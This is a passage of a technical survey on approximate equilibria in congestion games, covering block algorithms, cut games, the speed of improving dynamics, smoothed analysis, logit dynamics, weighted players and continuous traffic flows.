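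| Degree | Factor for players, true latencies | Factor for players, altered latencies | Factor for the potential of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 | 19.54 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 | 65.92 |

(All the factors hold up to an arbitrarily small ε. The last column is the direct approximation of the potential by Bilò and colleagues.)

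A road authority could make drivers actually respond to altered latencies by charging the difference as a toll. To aim for a low social cost, it would replace the potential in the program with the social cost. For linear latencies, the resulting tolls lower the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 2.012 if the authority refunds the money. No tolls that depend only on a road's latency function and number of users can do better, but tolls tailored to the particular game can achieve 2.

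### Why the condition has to cover every group

Without the constraints with z ≥ 1, the program for latency x would give a smaller λ, about 1.53. These constraints are unnecessary when the players respond to the true latencies, because a road with linear latency still has a linear latency after some of its users are frozen, but the altered latencies do not have this property.

Without those constraints, f' could also fall well below the true latency. The only lower limit would be f'(x) ≥ (x + 1)/2, so f' could be 5 on a road with nine users, where the true latency is 9. A driver might then stay on that road even though another would be much faster for her. The potential of the whole game could still be low, but the ratio would be bad for the group consisting of her alone.

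The cases n = 1, m = 0 and n = 0, m = 1 of the full condition rule this out, since together they say that

f(x) ≤ f'(x) ≤ λ · f(x).

The same two bounds ensure that the algorithm stops. During a phase, one block responds to the true latencies and the next block to the altered ones, so a q-move can raise Rosenthal's potential. But every move lowers the potential computed from f'. This is immediate for q-moves, which respond to the altered latencies. For a p-move, suppose that p is 1.62 and a player's true cost is 10. Her altered cost is then at least 10 before the move. After the move, her true cost is below 6.18, so her altered cost is below 1.611 · 6.18, which is less than 10.

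The newcomers can raise the true potential only slightly, because they have low solo costs and can always go back to their solo strategies. The rest of the proof is much like the original, with a few more error terms.

### What it would take to reach 1.5

For linear latencies, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of about 1.5 of the minimum potential, and getting below 1.5 is NP-hard. Replacing the q-moves with that algorithm does not give the players a guarantee of 1.5, because the 1.5 applies only to the whole group of players that the algorithm optimises.

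The block algorithm's proof needs a bound for every group within a settled block, which a low total potential does not guarantee. Optimising each group separately won't work, because there are too many groups and improving one can worsen another. The proof instead needs a procedure that, given a state, either finds a group that could cut its potential by more than a factor of about 1.5 or establishes that no such group exists.

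The procedure would also have to leave the settled players nearly undisturbed. An optimiser could still move many players at once, because the bound on this disturbance depends only on the movers' initial potential and on that potential not rising. Each joint move would therefore have to lower the movers' potential, and by enough that polynomially many moves suffice. At the end of the phase, newcomers' costs would also have to be at most slightly above those of their solo strategies.

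Even a perfect procedure of this kind would stop at 1.5, because a guarantee below 1.5 for every group of players would have to cover the group of all players, for which it is NP-hard. This limits the method but implies little about approximate equilibria themselves. In a game where all solo costs are similar, for example, simple q-moves lead to a 1.01-approximate equilibrium in polynomial time, even if the equilibrium's potential is twice the minimum.

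### Cut games, where a better optimiser did help

Each player in a cut game tries to maximize her earnings, the total weight of her links to the other side. A state is therefore a ρ-approximate equilibrium here if no player can increase her earnings by more than a factor of ρ by switching sides. Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna found a polynomial-time algorithm for ρ = 3 in 2010, and the block algorithm later gave the same factor.

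The 3 is again a stretch, and four players are enough to reach it. Players 1 and 2 are on opposite sides, joined by a link of weight 1. Each also has a link of weight 1 to a frozen player on her own side. Each earns 1 and would still earn 1 if she switched alone, because she would gain one link and lose the other. If both switch, all three links cross, and the pair's potential rises from 1 to 3.

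No sequence of improving moves by one player at a time leads to that joint switch. *Computing better approximate pure Nash equilibria in cut games via semidefinite programming* (Caragiannis and Jiang, 2022) therefore adds a step that searches the settling block for a group R whose potential would grow by more than a factor σ, just above 2.737, if all its members switched sides.

There are too many groups to try, so they relax the question. Each player in the block gets a unit vector instead of a yes-or-no answer. A vector that coincides with a fixed reference vector means that she belongs to R, the opposite vector means that she does not, and directions in between are allowed. The value to maximise is the group's potential after the switch minus σ times its potential now. This is a semidefinite program, which algorithms can solve efficiently. There are two outcomes:

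- If the best value is zero or less, no group in the block can gain by more than σ. One computation has covered every group at once.
- If it is positive, the algorithm turns the vectors back into a group. It first rotates each vector, from an angle θ with the reference vector to an angle of (π/2)(1 − cos θ). Then it cuts space with a random plane, and the players whose vectors lie on the same side as the reference vector switch together.

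On average, such a switch raises the potential by at least half the program's value. The algorithm repeats the random cut many times and keeps the best group. Between these joint switches, players also move individually.

The result is a 2.7371-approximate equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The exact factor is (1 + 2√13)/3, up to an arbitrarily small ε. The analysis of the rounding depends on two inequalities about triples of vectors. Caragiannis and Jiang prove the first, but they prove the second only for vectors in a common plane and rely on extensive numerical computation for the remaining cases.

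This is easier in cut games than in congestion games for two reasons. First, a player in a cut game has only one alternative, so a group's members determine its joint move, whereas in a congestion game the program would also have to choose a new strategy for each member. Second, a player with light links can never change anyone's earnings by more than the weight of those links. In a congestion game, a player with a low solo cost could end up on an expensive road that settled players use and raise their costs, unless the procedure prevents it.

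### The position at the end of 2026

For linear latencies, the best published factor still appears to be 1.61. There also seems to be no published lower bound, not even one that rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for 1.01-approximate equilibria in games with linear latencies and non-negative coefficients.

Recent results leave the question open. Scheder and Tantow's hardness proof requires much steeper latencies, and the hardness proof by Anagnostides and colleagues is about mixed equilibria. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* gives an algorithm that covers linear latencies, but it is fast only on average over random perturbations of the costs.

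Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi expected that much better factors might need new algorithmic ideas, because altered latencies can lower the stretch only so far. For linear latencies their program has already reached its limit of 29/18, so an improvement would have to come from a different way of settling the players, as it did in cut games, or from a proof that does not rely on the potential of every group.

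## When do the players' own improving moves reach an approximate equilibrium quickly?

The block algorithm needs someone to choose the starting state and decide who may move when, but real drivers start wherever they are and move when they please. Each improving move still lowers the potential by exactly what the mover saves, so how quickly the drivers reach an approximate equilibrium depends on how large each saving is compared with the whole potential.

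Suppose that every move lowers Φ by at least a fraction δ. After t moves the potential is at most (1 − δ)^t times its starting value Φ_0, and it can never fall below Φ_min. So there are at most

(1/δ) · ln(Φ_0/Φ_min)

moves. If δ is 0.001 and the players start at a million times the minimum, they make at most about 13,800 moves.

Suppose players switch only if doing so cuts their cost by more than a fraction ε, that is, they make only q-moves with q = 1/(1 − ε). The player with the highest cost has cost at least Φ/n, because the potential is never more than the players' total cost. Whenever she moves, Φ falls by more than a fraction ε/n, which limits the number of such moves. This argument fails when only low-cost players want to move. If the potential is 1,000,000 and a player with cost 100 halves her cost, Φ falls by only 0.005%. Other players can then push her cost back up, so she may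 halve it again and again. Skopalik and Vöcking showed that in some non-symmetric games this goes on for exponentially many moves, even with bounded jumps.

### Symmetric games

In a symmetric game, a high-cost player who sees a low-cost player make a good move could have made it herself. Chien and Sinclair turned this into a theorem, first presented in 2007. Suppose that the latencies are positive whole numbers with α-bounded jumps, and that no player's cost ever exceeds C. At each step, the player who can save the largest fraction of her cost moves, as long as that fraction is more than ε. Then, from any starting state, the players reach a 1/(1 − ε)-approximate equilibrium after at most about

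(nα/ε) · ln(nC)

moves. The proof applies the copying lemma to each move.

1. Suppose that player i's move lowers her cost from x to y. Any other player j could have adopted the same strategy at a cost of at most αy.
2. Player j could not save a larger fraction than i, or she would have moved instead. If j's present cost is z, this means that αy/z ≥ y/x, and so z ≤ αx.
3. No player therefore pays more than αx, and Φ is at most nαx. The move lowers Φ by more than εx, which is at least a fraction ε/(nα) of it.
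4. Φ starts at no more than nC and is always at least 1, so the basic count with δ = ε/(nα) gives the theorem.

For 100 drivers with linear latencies, ε = 0.1 and costs up to 10,000, the bound is about 27,600 moves, or 276 per driver. Doubling every latency would raise the bound by fewer than 1,400 moves.

The theorem even covers games whose exact equilibria are PLS-complete to find. Chien and Sinclair build such games with α = 2, and the highest potential of any state is at most three times the lowest. The players therefore stop after about 2.2n/ε moves, although they might need exponentially many to reach an exact equilibrium. (These games owe their symmetry to costly gates, which distort the approximate equilibria.)

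### Who moves first, and how fussy the players are

The same bound holds if the player with the highest cost moves first among those who want to move. Suppose that i moves, lowering her cost from x to y, while a player j with a higher cost z stays put. Then j had no move that would save her more than a fraction ε of her cost, so copying i's move would have cost her at least (1 − ε)z. It would also have cost her at most αy, which is less than α(1 − ε)x, so z is again less than αx. The bound also holds if the player with the largest absolute saving moves first.

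Players can even take turns in an arbitrary order, chosen by an adversary, provided that everyone gets a turn at least once in every T turns. Chien and Sinclair prove that the game then settles within about

n(α + 1)/(ε(1 − ε)) · ln(nC) · T

turns. For the 100 drivers, taking turns in a fixed rotation, this is about 4.6 million turns, and drivers would decline many of them.

The proof follows the player h with the highest cost, x, at the start of a round of T turns.

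- If her cost falls before her turn, others must have left her roads. The first player to leave a road was paying at least its original latency there, and she saved more than a fraction ε of her cost. Together, those who left therefore lowered Φ by at least ε times the fall in h's cost.
- If h moves on her turn, she saves more than a fraction ε of whatever cost she has left, so Φ has fallen by at least εx in total.
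- If h declines, copying any other player would not have saved her enough. Every other player's cost is then at least (1 − ε)/α times hers, so whoever does move saves a sizeable amount.

If any player wants to move, Φ falls by at least a fraction ε(1 − ε)/(n(α + 1)) during the round.

Players can also have different tolerances. A player's tolerance is the fraction of her cost that a move must save before she switches. Let the player with the largest relative saving move first. Chien and Sinclair show that there are at most nα/(ε(1 − ε_max)) · ln(nC) steps at which some player with tolerance at least ε wants to move, where ε_max is the highest tolerance of any player. This bound does not depend on tolerances below ε, so players with low tolerances cannot make players with high tolerances move often.

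However, less tolerant players can delay more tolerant ones. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which one tolerant player wants to move only after n players with tolerance 0 have reached an exact equilibrium among themselves, which can take exponentially many moves.

### A few roads with large jumps

Suppose that one road has an arbitrary latency, which might jump from 1 to 1,000,000 when one more driver joins. Copying can then fail only if the mover already uses that road and stays on it, because the copier would be an extra user. But as long as all the moves are of this kind, the number of users on the road stays the same, so its latency is constant and its users play a game with bounded jumps among themselves. That game settles quickly, and then someone has to make a move that everyone could have copied.

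By applying this idea repeatedly, Chien and Sinclair prove that with k such roads the number of moves is at most the original bound raised to the power 2^k. For the 100 drivers and one such road, the bound rises from 27,600 moves to about 760 million. The bound is polynomial for any fixed k, but not for all congestion games, because making an arbitrary game symmetric takes one gate with a large jump for every player, so k grows with the number of players.

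### Without symmetry, the total cost settles first

In non-symmetric games the players' moves may take exponentially long to make everyone nearly content, but they bring the social cost down quickly. Awerbuch and colleagues proved this in 2008. Write D(S) for the sum of what each player could save by switching alone. For linear latencies, their argument gives

C(S) ≤ 2.5 · C(S_opt) + 1.5 · D(S).

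The proof extends the Nash inequality to states that are not equilibria. C(S) is at most D(S) plus the sum of o · f(n + 1) over all resources, where n players use the resource in S and o use it in S_opt. The inequality o(n + 1) ≤ (5/3)o² + (1/3)n², which holds for whole numbers, bounds this sum by (5/3) · C(S_opt) + (1/3) · C(S). Rearranging gives C(S) ≤ (5/2) · C(S_opt) + (3/2) · D(S). At an equilibrium D(S) is 0, so the bound reduces to the price of anarchy of 5/2.

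Players who cannot save more than a fraction ε of their cost contribute at most ε · C(S) to D(S). Call the others restless. If the restless players' possible savings add up to more than δ · C(S), at least one of them can save more than δ · C(S)/n, which is at least δΦ(S)/n. So if the player with the largest absolute saving always moves, the basic count allows at most

(n/δ) · ln(Φ_0/Φ_min)

moves before the restless players' savings add up to δ · C(S) or less. With ε = δ = 0.01, the social cost is then at most 2.58 times the optimum. The proof needs no symmetry, because it only looks for one large saving and does not care whose it is.

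In that state, some players may still be able to cut their costs greatly by switching strategies. If the social cost is 1,000,000 and δ is 0.01, the savings available to such players can add up to 10,000. For example, 100 players could each have a cost of 101 when switching alone would reduce it to 1.

The social cost may also rise again as these players continue to move. But the potential Φ keeps falling, and with linear latencies the social cost is at most twice Φ, so it never exceeds about 5.2 times the optimum afterwards.

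Awerbuch and colleagues also prove a version in which an adversary chooses the order and everyone gets a turn at least once in every T turns. The bound grows by a factor of T/ε and a constant that depends on the jumps. They consider the restless player with the largest possible saving and add up the costs of all the players who move before her turn. If the total is large, those moves have lowered Φ substantially, because each player who moved saved more than a fraction ε of its cost. If the total is small, the moves can't have changed her cost or the costs of her alternatives by much, so she still wants to move and saves at least half of what she could have saved at first.

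The threshold ε is essential because, if players take any improvement, however small, the social cost can remain high for exponentially many moves, even when latencies are linear and every player gets regular turns. Awerbuch and colleagues show this with a game that simulates a binary counter with n digits. Each player in the counter has a high cost and an escape road that would have low latency if it were empty. A group of about √n other players moves from one escape road to the next, occupying each just when its owner gets her turn. The owners never leave, and the social cost stays above the optimum by a factor that grows like √n/log n.

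### Random noise in the latencies

These slow games need carefully chosen latencies. Smoothed analysis tests how much that careful choice matters. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice. An adversary chooses a game, we make small random changes to its numbers, and we ask how long an algorithm takes on average over those changes.

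Yiannis Giannakopoulos applies this to congestion games in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*. He scales all latencies to lie between 0 and 1 and makes each value f_e(x) an independent random number whose probability density is at most φ. (This φ measures the noise and is unrelated to the potential Φ.) With φ = 1, every latency is uniformly random and the adversary controls only the strategies. With φ = 1,000, the adversary can confine each latency to a range of width 0.001.

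Players start anywhere and make (1 + ε)-moves in any order. Let c_max and c_min be the largest and smallest latency values in the game, with n players and m resources. The potential is a sum of at most nm latencies, so it is at most nm · c_max. Every player pays at least c_min, so every move saves more than c_min · ε/(1 + ε). The number of moves is therefore less than

(1 + 1/ε) · nm · c_max/c_min.

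This bound is useful unless some latency is tiny compared with others. Random latencies are rarely tiny, but that alone does not keep the bound small on average. If X is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the average of 1/X is infinite, because the values of X between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on each contribute about 2.3.

Giannakopoulos therefore adds a cruder bound. Φ depends only on how many players use each resource, and it falls with every move, so the players can never return to the same numbers of users. There are at most (n + 1)^m combinations of these numbers, so there are at most that many moves. This cap is exponential, but the average of 1/X under the cap grows only with the cap's logarithm, which is polynomial in n and m. With a cap of 10^20, for example, the average is about 47. Since any of the nm latencies could be the tiny one, the expected number of moves is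 at most about φn²m³/ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

A game in which (1 + ε)-moves take exponentially long must therefore be a rare exception among games with nearly the same latencies. The known constructions rely on roads with zero latency up to some number of users, or on weights that grow exponentially. Noise that preserved a weight 2^100 times smaller than another would have to be about that small too, so φ would be about 2^100 and the bound would be useless. The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular game. The noise changes only the latencies, and the adversary still chooses the strategies, so the difficulty of the worst cases depends on the latency values as well as on which roads each player can use.

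If every latency value gets independent noise, a road can become faster when more drivers use it. Giannakopoulos avoids this in two variants of the model. In the first, the noise affects the size of each upward jump in latency, so latencies still rise with the number of drivers, and the bound is about φnmk²/ε for k jumps in total. In the second, latencies are polynomials of degree d, the noise affects only their non-zero coefficients, and the bound is about φn^(d+1)m³/ε.

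Noise can also help with exact equilibria. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, consider games in which no switch changes more than B resources. A player's saving then depends only on her old and new strategies and on the numbers of users on at most B resources. If every player has at most k strategies, there are fewer than nk² · n^B such combinations. Each gives a positive saving below t with probability at most φt, so a very small saving is unlikely anywhere in the game. The expected number of improving moves to an exact equilibrium is at most of order φ · n^(B+3) · k² · m². This is polynomial for constant B, although finding an equilibrium in these games is PLS-complete in the worst case.

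### Players who choose at random

Drivers may also make mistakes, more often when two routes have similar costs. In logit dynamics, a random player moves at each step and chooses each of her strategies with probability proportional to e^(−T · cost), given what the others are doing. With T = 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and with a very large T she almost always takes a best response.

By Rosenthal's identity, the ratio of the probabilities of two strategies is e^(−T · difference in Φ). In the long run, the dynamics therefore visit each state S with probability proportional to e^(−T · Φ(S)), the Gibbs distribution. In the two-driver game, Φ is 2 when both go direct and 4 in the other three states. Both drivers go direct 71% of the time at T = 1 and 95% of the time at T = 2.

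Transport planners use the same choice rule in traffic models. *Conditional Stochastic User Equilibrium as a Gibbs Distribution* (2026) derives a Gibbs distribution for travellers who respond to the latency on each road before they join it. The distribution's potential adds up f(0), ..., f(k − 1) on a road with k users, whereas Rosenthal's adds up f(1), ..., f(k). The normalising constant, a sum over all states, cancels out of each traveller's choice, so simulating the travellers one at a time avoids computing it.

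However, players can take very long to reach the Gibbs distribution even when they find an equilibrium almost at once. Kleer (2021), in *Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution in Congestion Games*, gives an example with two players and two roads, where a road costs nothing for one user and M for two. The two states in which the players use different roads are both equilibria, and each has a probability of nearly 1/2 in the Gibbs distribution. To get from one to the other, the players must first share a road, which takes about e^(TM) steps, or roughly 500 million when TM is 20.

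Kleer's remedy is to let two random players swap strategies in half of the steps, which leaves Φ unchanged in a symmetric game. He proves that in extension-parallel networks, where every equilibrium is a global minimum of the potential, this brings the players close to the Gibbs distribution in about n³ steps, times a few logarithmic factors. One of these factors is the logarithm of T times the highest potential, whereas the number of steps in the example above was exponential in that product. For 100 drivers, this is still tens of millions of steps.

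The proof uses an exchange property of the potential in these networks. If a route has more drivers in one state than in another, then there is a second route with fewer drivers in the first state than in the other, such that the following two moves together do not raise the sum of the two potentials. One driver moves from the first route to the second in the first state, and one driver moves from the second route to the first in the other state. This property rules out barriers like the one in the two-road example once swaps handle who uses which route. It fails even for two pairs of parallel roads in series. Where it holds and latencies are whole numbers, a large T gives a nearly uniform sample of all the equilibria, in time polynomial in the highest potential.

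Some games without barriers mix much faster than this bound suggests. *Cutoff for congestion dynamics and related generalized exclusion processes* (2025) finds that, in one special family of games with n players, the logit dynamics stay far from the Gibbs distribution until about (1/2) · n · ln n steps, or about 230 steps for 100 players, and then approach it abruptly.

*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) bounds the time until the expected potential is within ε of its best value, for potential games in general. When a fixed gap separates the best potential from the next best, the bound is polynomial in 1/ε. It is exponential in the number of players, as expected for a method that minimises the potential in every game.

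Once the players reach the Gibbs distribution, the expected potential is at most n · ln(s)/T above its minimum if each of the n players has s strategies. Because each player's strategy follows the logit rule given everyone else's, she could save at most ln(s)/T on average by switching, which is a bound n times smaller. For example, if 100 drivers have ten routes each and T is 10 per minute, the expected potential is within about 23 minutes of its minimum, and each driver could save at most 14 seconds on average.

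This guarantee is additive, so it is weak for a driver with a very short trip. If her two routes take one and two seconds, she takes the slower one about 46% of the time.

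## What happens when players have different weights or are negligibly small?

Rosenthal's potential relies on every player slowing a road by the same amount. In a weighted congestion game, each player u has a weight w_u > 0, and the latency of a resource depends on its load, the total weight of its users. A lorry of weight 2 slows a road as much as two cars of weight 1. Such games may have no exact potential and no equilibrium, although approximate versions of both exist. When traffic instead consists of so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on the others, every equilibrium minimises the potential, which is not always true in the original game.

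### A lorry and a car

Suppose that a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 share a road with latency x² at load x, so each has latency 9. If the car arrives first, the latencies on arrival are 1 and 9, which sum to 10. If the lorry arrives first, they are 4 and 9, which sum to 13. The proof of Rosenthal's identity fails here because it treats the player who moves as the last to arrive, which requires the sum to be the same in every order.

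We can try multiplying each player's cost by her weight, which never affects her choices. The sums become 1·1 + 2·9 = 19 and 2·4 + 1·9 = 17, which still differ. With latency x instead, both sums equal 7 (1·1 + 2·3 and 2·2 + 1·3).

Some games with quadratic latencies have no equilibrium, so no potential function can work for quadratic latencies in general. In one such game, roads A and A′ have latency 9x, and roads B and B′ have latency 2x². The lorry can use {A, B} or {A′, B′}, and the car can use {A, B′} or {A′, B}. They always share exactly one road, and whenever either driver switches routes, the shared road changes from one latency type to the other.

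| Shared road | Lorry's cost | Car's cost | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A′ | 27 + 8 = 35 | 27 + 2 = 29 | the car, down to 27 |
| B or B′ | 18 + 18 = 36 | 18 + 9 = 27 | the lorry, down to 35 |

The two drivers can keep switching in a cycle forever, so the game has no potential, because a potential would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. But when the drivers share B or B′, the lorry can cut its cost only by a factor of 36/35, so the state is a 1.03-approximate equilibrium.

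### Linear and exponential latencies

For linear latencies a_e·x + b_e, multiplying by the weights is enough. If X_e is the load of resource e, the potential is

Φ(S) = sum over e of [ a_e · (X_e² + sum of w_u² over the users of e)/2 + b_e · X_e ].

When a player of weight w joins a resource with load X, the resource's term in Φ rises by w · (a(X + w) + b), her weight times her new latency there. Her switch therefore changes Φ by w times the change in her cost. A function with this property is a weighted potential, and its local minima are equilibria, as before. When all weights are 1, the formula is Rosenthal's.

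Exponential latencies also work if every resource uses the same base, as in a_e · 2^x. Let Φ be the sum of a_e · 2^X_e. A player who joins a resource raises its term by her new latency times (1 − 2^(−w)), a factor that depends only on her weight. Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019) state in *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* that linear and exponential latencies are the only smooth ones that guarantee a potential when there are three or more players.

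When players have different weights, the potential of an equilibrium can be further above the minimum than when weights are equal. With linear latencies and equal weights, the stretch, which is the largest possible ratio of an equilibrium's potential to the minimum, is 2. The proof uses an inequality that holds only for whole numbers of users, so it doesn't cover arbitrary weights. For those, Caragiannis, Fanelli, Gravin and Skopalik prove a bound of (3 + √5)/2, about 2.618, in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*.

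A chain of drivers shows that this bound is tight. Let g be the golden ratio, about 1.618, for which g² = g + 1. Driver i has weight g^i and can use road i − 1 or road i. Road i has latency x/g^(2i), except that the last road has the same latency function as the one before it. If every driver takes the higher-numbered of her two roads, each contributes 1 to the potential, apart from the last driver, who contributes g². If every driver takes the lower-numbered road, each contributes g². This second state is an equilibrium because each driver would have the same latency if she switched, which for all but the last driver means sharing the next driver's road. With 100 drivers the ratio of the two potentials is about 2.58, and it approaches g² ≈ 2.618 as the chain grows.

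The version of the block algorithm for weighted games can start from any state. With linear latencies, it reaches a state where no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor slightly above 2.618 by switching strategy alone.

### Replacing the game with a nearby one

For latencies of degree d ≥ 2, Caragiannis and colleagues alter the latencies so that a potential exists. Expanding a power of the load, such as (w_1 + w_2)² = w_1² + 2w_1w_2 + w_2², gives products of weights with different coefficients. They raise every coefficient in the k-th power to k!, the largest that can occur. For k = 2 this gives 2w_1² + 2w_1w_2 + 2w_2², so the car and the lorry on a road with latency x² would each have a latency of 14 instead of 9.

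The altered game has a weighted potential and therefore an equilibrium. Each player's altered cost is at least her true cost and at most d! times it. If S is an equilibrium of the altered game, and a player's switch would lead to S', then

true cost in S ≤ altered cost in S ≤ altered cost in S' ≤ d! · true cost in S'.

So every weighted game with polynomial latencies of degree d has a d!-approximate equilibrium. This was the first general existence result for such games, but the factor grows quickly, from 2 for degree 2 to 24 for degree 4. For fixed d, running the block algorithm on the altered game finds a d^(2d+o(d))-approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

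### Potentials that fall only when the saving is large

A function of the state is an α-approximate potential if it falls whenever a player makes an α-move, which is a change of strategy that cuts her cost by more than a factor α. It may rise when she saves less. As with Rosenthal's potential, players who make only α-moves must eventually stop, and the state they reach is an α-approximate equilibrium. Any state that minimises the function is also an α-approximate equilibrium.

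Hansknecht, Klimm and Skopalik build such functions in a 2014 article also called *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*. They keep Rosenthal's sum of costs on arrival, but multiply each cost by the player's weight and order the arrivals on each road by weight. When a player moves, they treat her as arriving last on her roads, as in Rosenthal's proof, and bound how much this changes the sum.

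If the heavier vehicle arrives first in our example, the sum is 17, and moving the lorry to the end raises it by 2, to 19. This difference is one ninth of the lorry's weighted cost of 18. For quadratic latencies the difference is never more than a quarter of the mover's weighted cost, which gives a factor of 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. The same method gives factors of about 1.785 for degree 3 and 2.326 for degree 4. If the lightest player arrives first, the factor is at most d + 1 for every degree d. Hansknecht and colleagues also prove a factor of 3/2 for concave latencies, which rise more slowly as the load grows.

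Caragiannis and Fanelli lowered the general factor from d + 1 to d with a function that does not use any order of arrival. For a road with latency x^k and load X, its term is

X^(k+1)/(k+1) + (k/(k+1)) · (sum of w_u^(k+1) over the users).

The term X^(k+1) is the road's social cost, with each player's cost multiplied by her weight. The sum on the right is what this social cost would be if each player had the road to herself. The function is therefore a weighted average of the two. For k = 1, it is the exact potential for linear latencies.

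To find the factor, we compare the mover's weighted cost on a road with the amount by which her presence raises the road's term. For latency x², let r be the load of the other users divided by her own weight. The comparison gives the ratio

(1 + r)²/(1 + r + r²),

which is 1 when r = 0, reaches 4/3 when the others weigh as much as she does, and returns towards 1 as r grows. So joining a road raises the function by at most her weighted cost there, and leaving a road lowers it by at least three quarters of her weighted cost there. If her switch cuts her cost by more than 4/3, the function must fall. On the road shared by the car and the lorry, the function is (27 + 2·9)/3 = 15. If the lorry left, it would fall by 14, compared with the lorry's weighted cost of 18.

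For latency x^k, the ratio is always between 1 and k, which gives the factor d. The factor is much closer to 1 if no player dominates a road. If the other users of every road together always weigh at least τk times as much as any one user, the function is an e^(1/τ)-approximate potential, so τ = 10 gives a factor of about 1.11. Caragiannis and Fanelli conjecture that comparing road by road in this way cannot improve on d in general.

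### Games with no good approximate equilibrium

For two players, Hansknecht and colleagues find the exact threshold, the smallest factor for which an approximate equilibrium always exists. For quadratic latencies it is about 1.054. Their worst games have the same structure as the one with the lorry and the car, but with weights and latencies chosen to make this factor as large as possible.

Two-player games cannot rule out approximate equilibria with large factors, however. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2020), in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, prove that any game with non-decreasing latencies has an approximate equilibrium with a factor equal to its number of players. To rule out larger factors, they use one heavy player of weight 1 and a growing number n of light players of weight w.

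The game has two main roads, a and b, and n pairs of side roads, a_i and b_i. The heavy player takes either a and all the side roads a_i, or b and all the side roads b_i. Light player i takes either a and b_i, or b and a_i. Each light player therefore always shares either a main road or a side road with the heavy player. The main roads have latency x^k, and the side roads have latency βx^d, which is very sensitive to a small extra load when d is large.

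Take d = 100 and k = 2, with 16 light players of weight 0.03 and β = 0.0135. By symmetry, we can assume the heavy player is on a.

- If no light player is on a, the heavy player meets a light player on every side road, and her cost is about 5.15. She could switch to the other side for about 2.41.
- If some light player is on a, that player pays at least 1.06. She could switch to b and her other side road for at most 0.49.

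In every outcome, some player can cut her cost by a factor of more than 2.14, so this game has no 2.14-approximate equilibrium. With the best choice of numbers for each degree d, the factor grows at least as fast as √d/(2 ln d) for large d.

| Degree | Every game has an equilibrium with factor | Some games have none below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 | 1.054 |
| 3 | 1.785 | 1.074 |
| 4 | 2.326 | 1.153 |
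| large d | d | about √d/(2 ln d) |

The gap between d and roughly √d is still wide. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weighted game has an α-approximate equilibrium is NP-complete for every rational α below their non-existence bound. For arbitrary non-decreasing latencies, their non-existence bound is of order n/ln n, which nearly matches the factor n that always guarantees an approximate equilibrium.

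### Cheaper equilibria for a larger factor

Weights also raise the price of stability. With equal weights and latencies of degree d, some equilibrium costs at most d + 1 times the optimum. With arbitrary weights, Christodoulou and colleagues showed in 2018 that even the best equilibrium can cost about (d/(2 ln d))^(d+1) times the optimum, which is nearly as bad as the worst equilibrium can be. Their games use weights that grow geometrically, so the heaviest player is far heavier than the lightest.

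They therefore looked for a bound that depends on W, the ratio of the heaviest weight to the lightest. Their approximate potential starts from Faulhaber's formula, a classical expression for sums of powers:

1^m + 2^m + ... + k^m = k^(m+1)/(m+1) + k^m/2 + lower terms.

The left side is Rosenthal's potential for a road with latency x^m and k users, which is defined only for whole numbers, while the right side is defined for any load. The new potential keeps the first two terms of the right side and scales the load by a factor γ of at least 1. A larger γ emphasises the first term, which is proportional to the road's social cost, so the minimiser has a lower social cost but satisfies the equilibrium condition less tightly.

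For every α from 2(d+1)W/(2W + d + 1) to d + 1, the result is an α-approximate equilibrium that costs at most

1 + ((d + 1)/α − 1) · W

times the optimum. With degree 10 and W = 2, the smallest possible α is about 2.93, at a cost of at most 6.5 times the optimum. Accepting α = 5.5 lowers the bound to 3.

The potential of Caragiannis and Fanelli gives a bound without W, but only for α between d and d + 1. They increase the share of the social cost in their weighted average and then apply the potential method, starting α-moves from the optimum. The players stop at an α-approximate equilibrium that costs at most (d + 1)/α times the optimum. For degree 10, this gives a 10-approximate equilibrium that costs at most 1.1 times the optimum, whatever the weights. At α = d + 1 the function is the social cost, so the optimum is a (d + 1)-approximate equilibrium, as in the unweighted case.

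Approximate potentials are also useful when all players have equal weights. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) uses one to design latency increases for a planner with an uncertain forecast of demand. The planner minimises an approximate potential for the forecast demand, then raises latencies so that the approximate equilibrium becomes exact at the same social cost. With a confidence parameter β between 1 and d + 1, some equilibrium has social cost at most (d + 1)/β times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most β(d + 1) times if it is wrong.

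### Traffic as a continuous flow

If we split a fixed load X into ever smaller players, the weighted sum of their costs on arrival approaches the integral of the latency function from 0 to X, and the order of arrival no longer matters.

In the continuous model, each population of travellers has a total demand, such as 1,000 vehicles an hour, which it can split among its routes in any proportions. Each road's latency is a continuous function of its load and never falls as the load grows. A flow is an equilibrium if every route in use has the lowest latency available to its population. A traveller considering a switch compares latencies at the current loads, because her own move adds nothing to them.

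The potential of a flow with loads X_e is

Φ = sum over all roads of the integral of f_e(t) from t = 0 to X_e.

*Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) credits Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten with introducing this approach to traffic equilibrium. The function is often called the Beckmann potential. For a road with latency ax + b, the integral is aX²/2 + bX.

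Moving a little traffic from route P to route Q changes Φ at a rate equal to the latency of Q minus the latency of P. A flow is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no small shift lowers Φ. Each road's integral is convex because its slope, the latency, never falls, so Φ is convex too. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so every equilibrium minimises Φ, and the stretch is 1.

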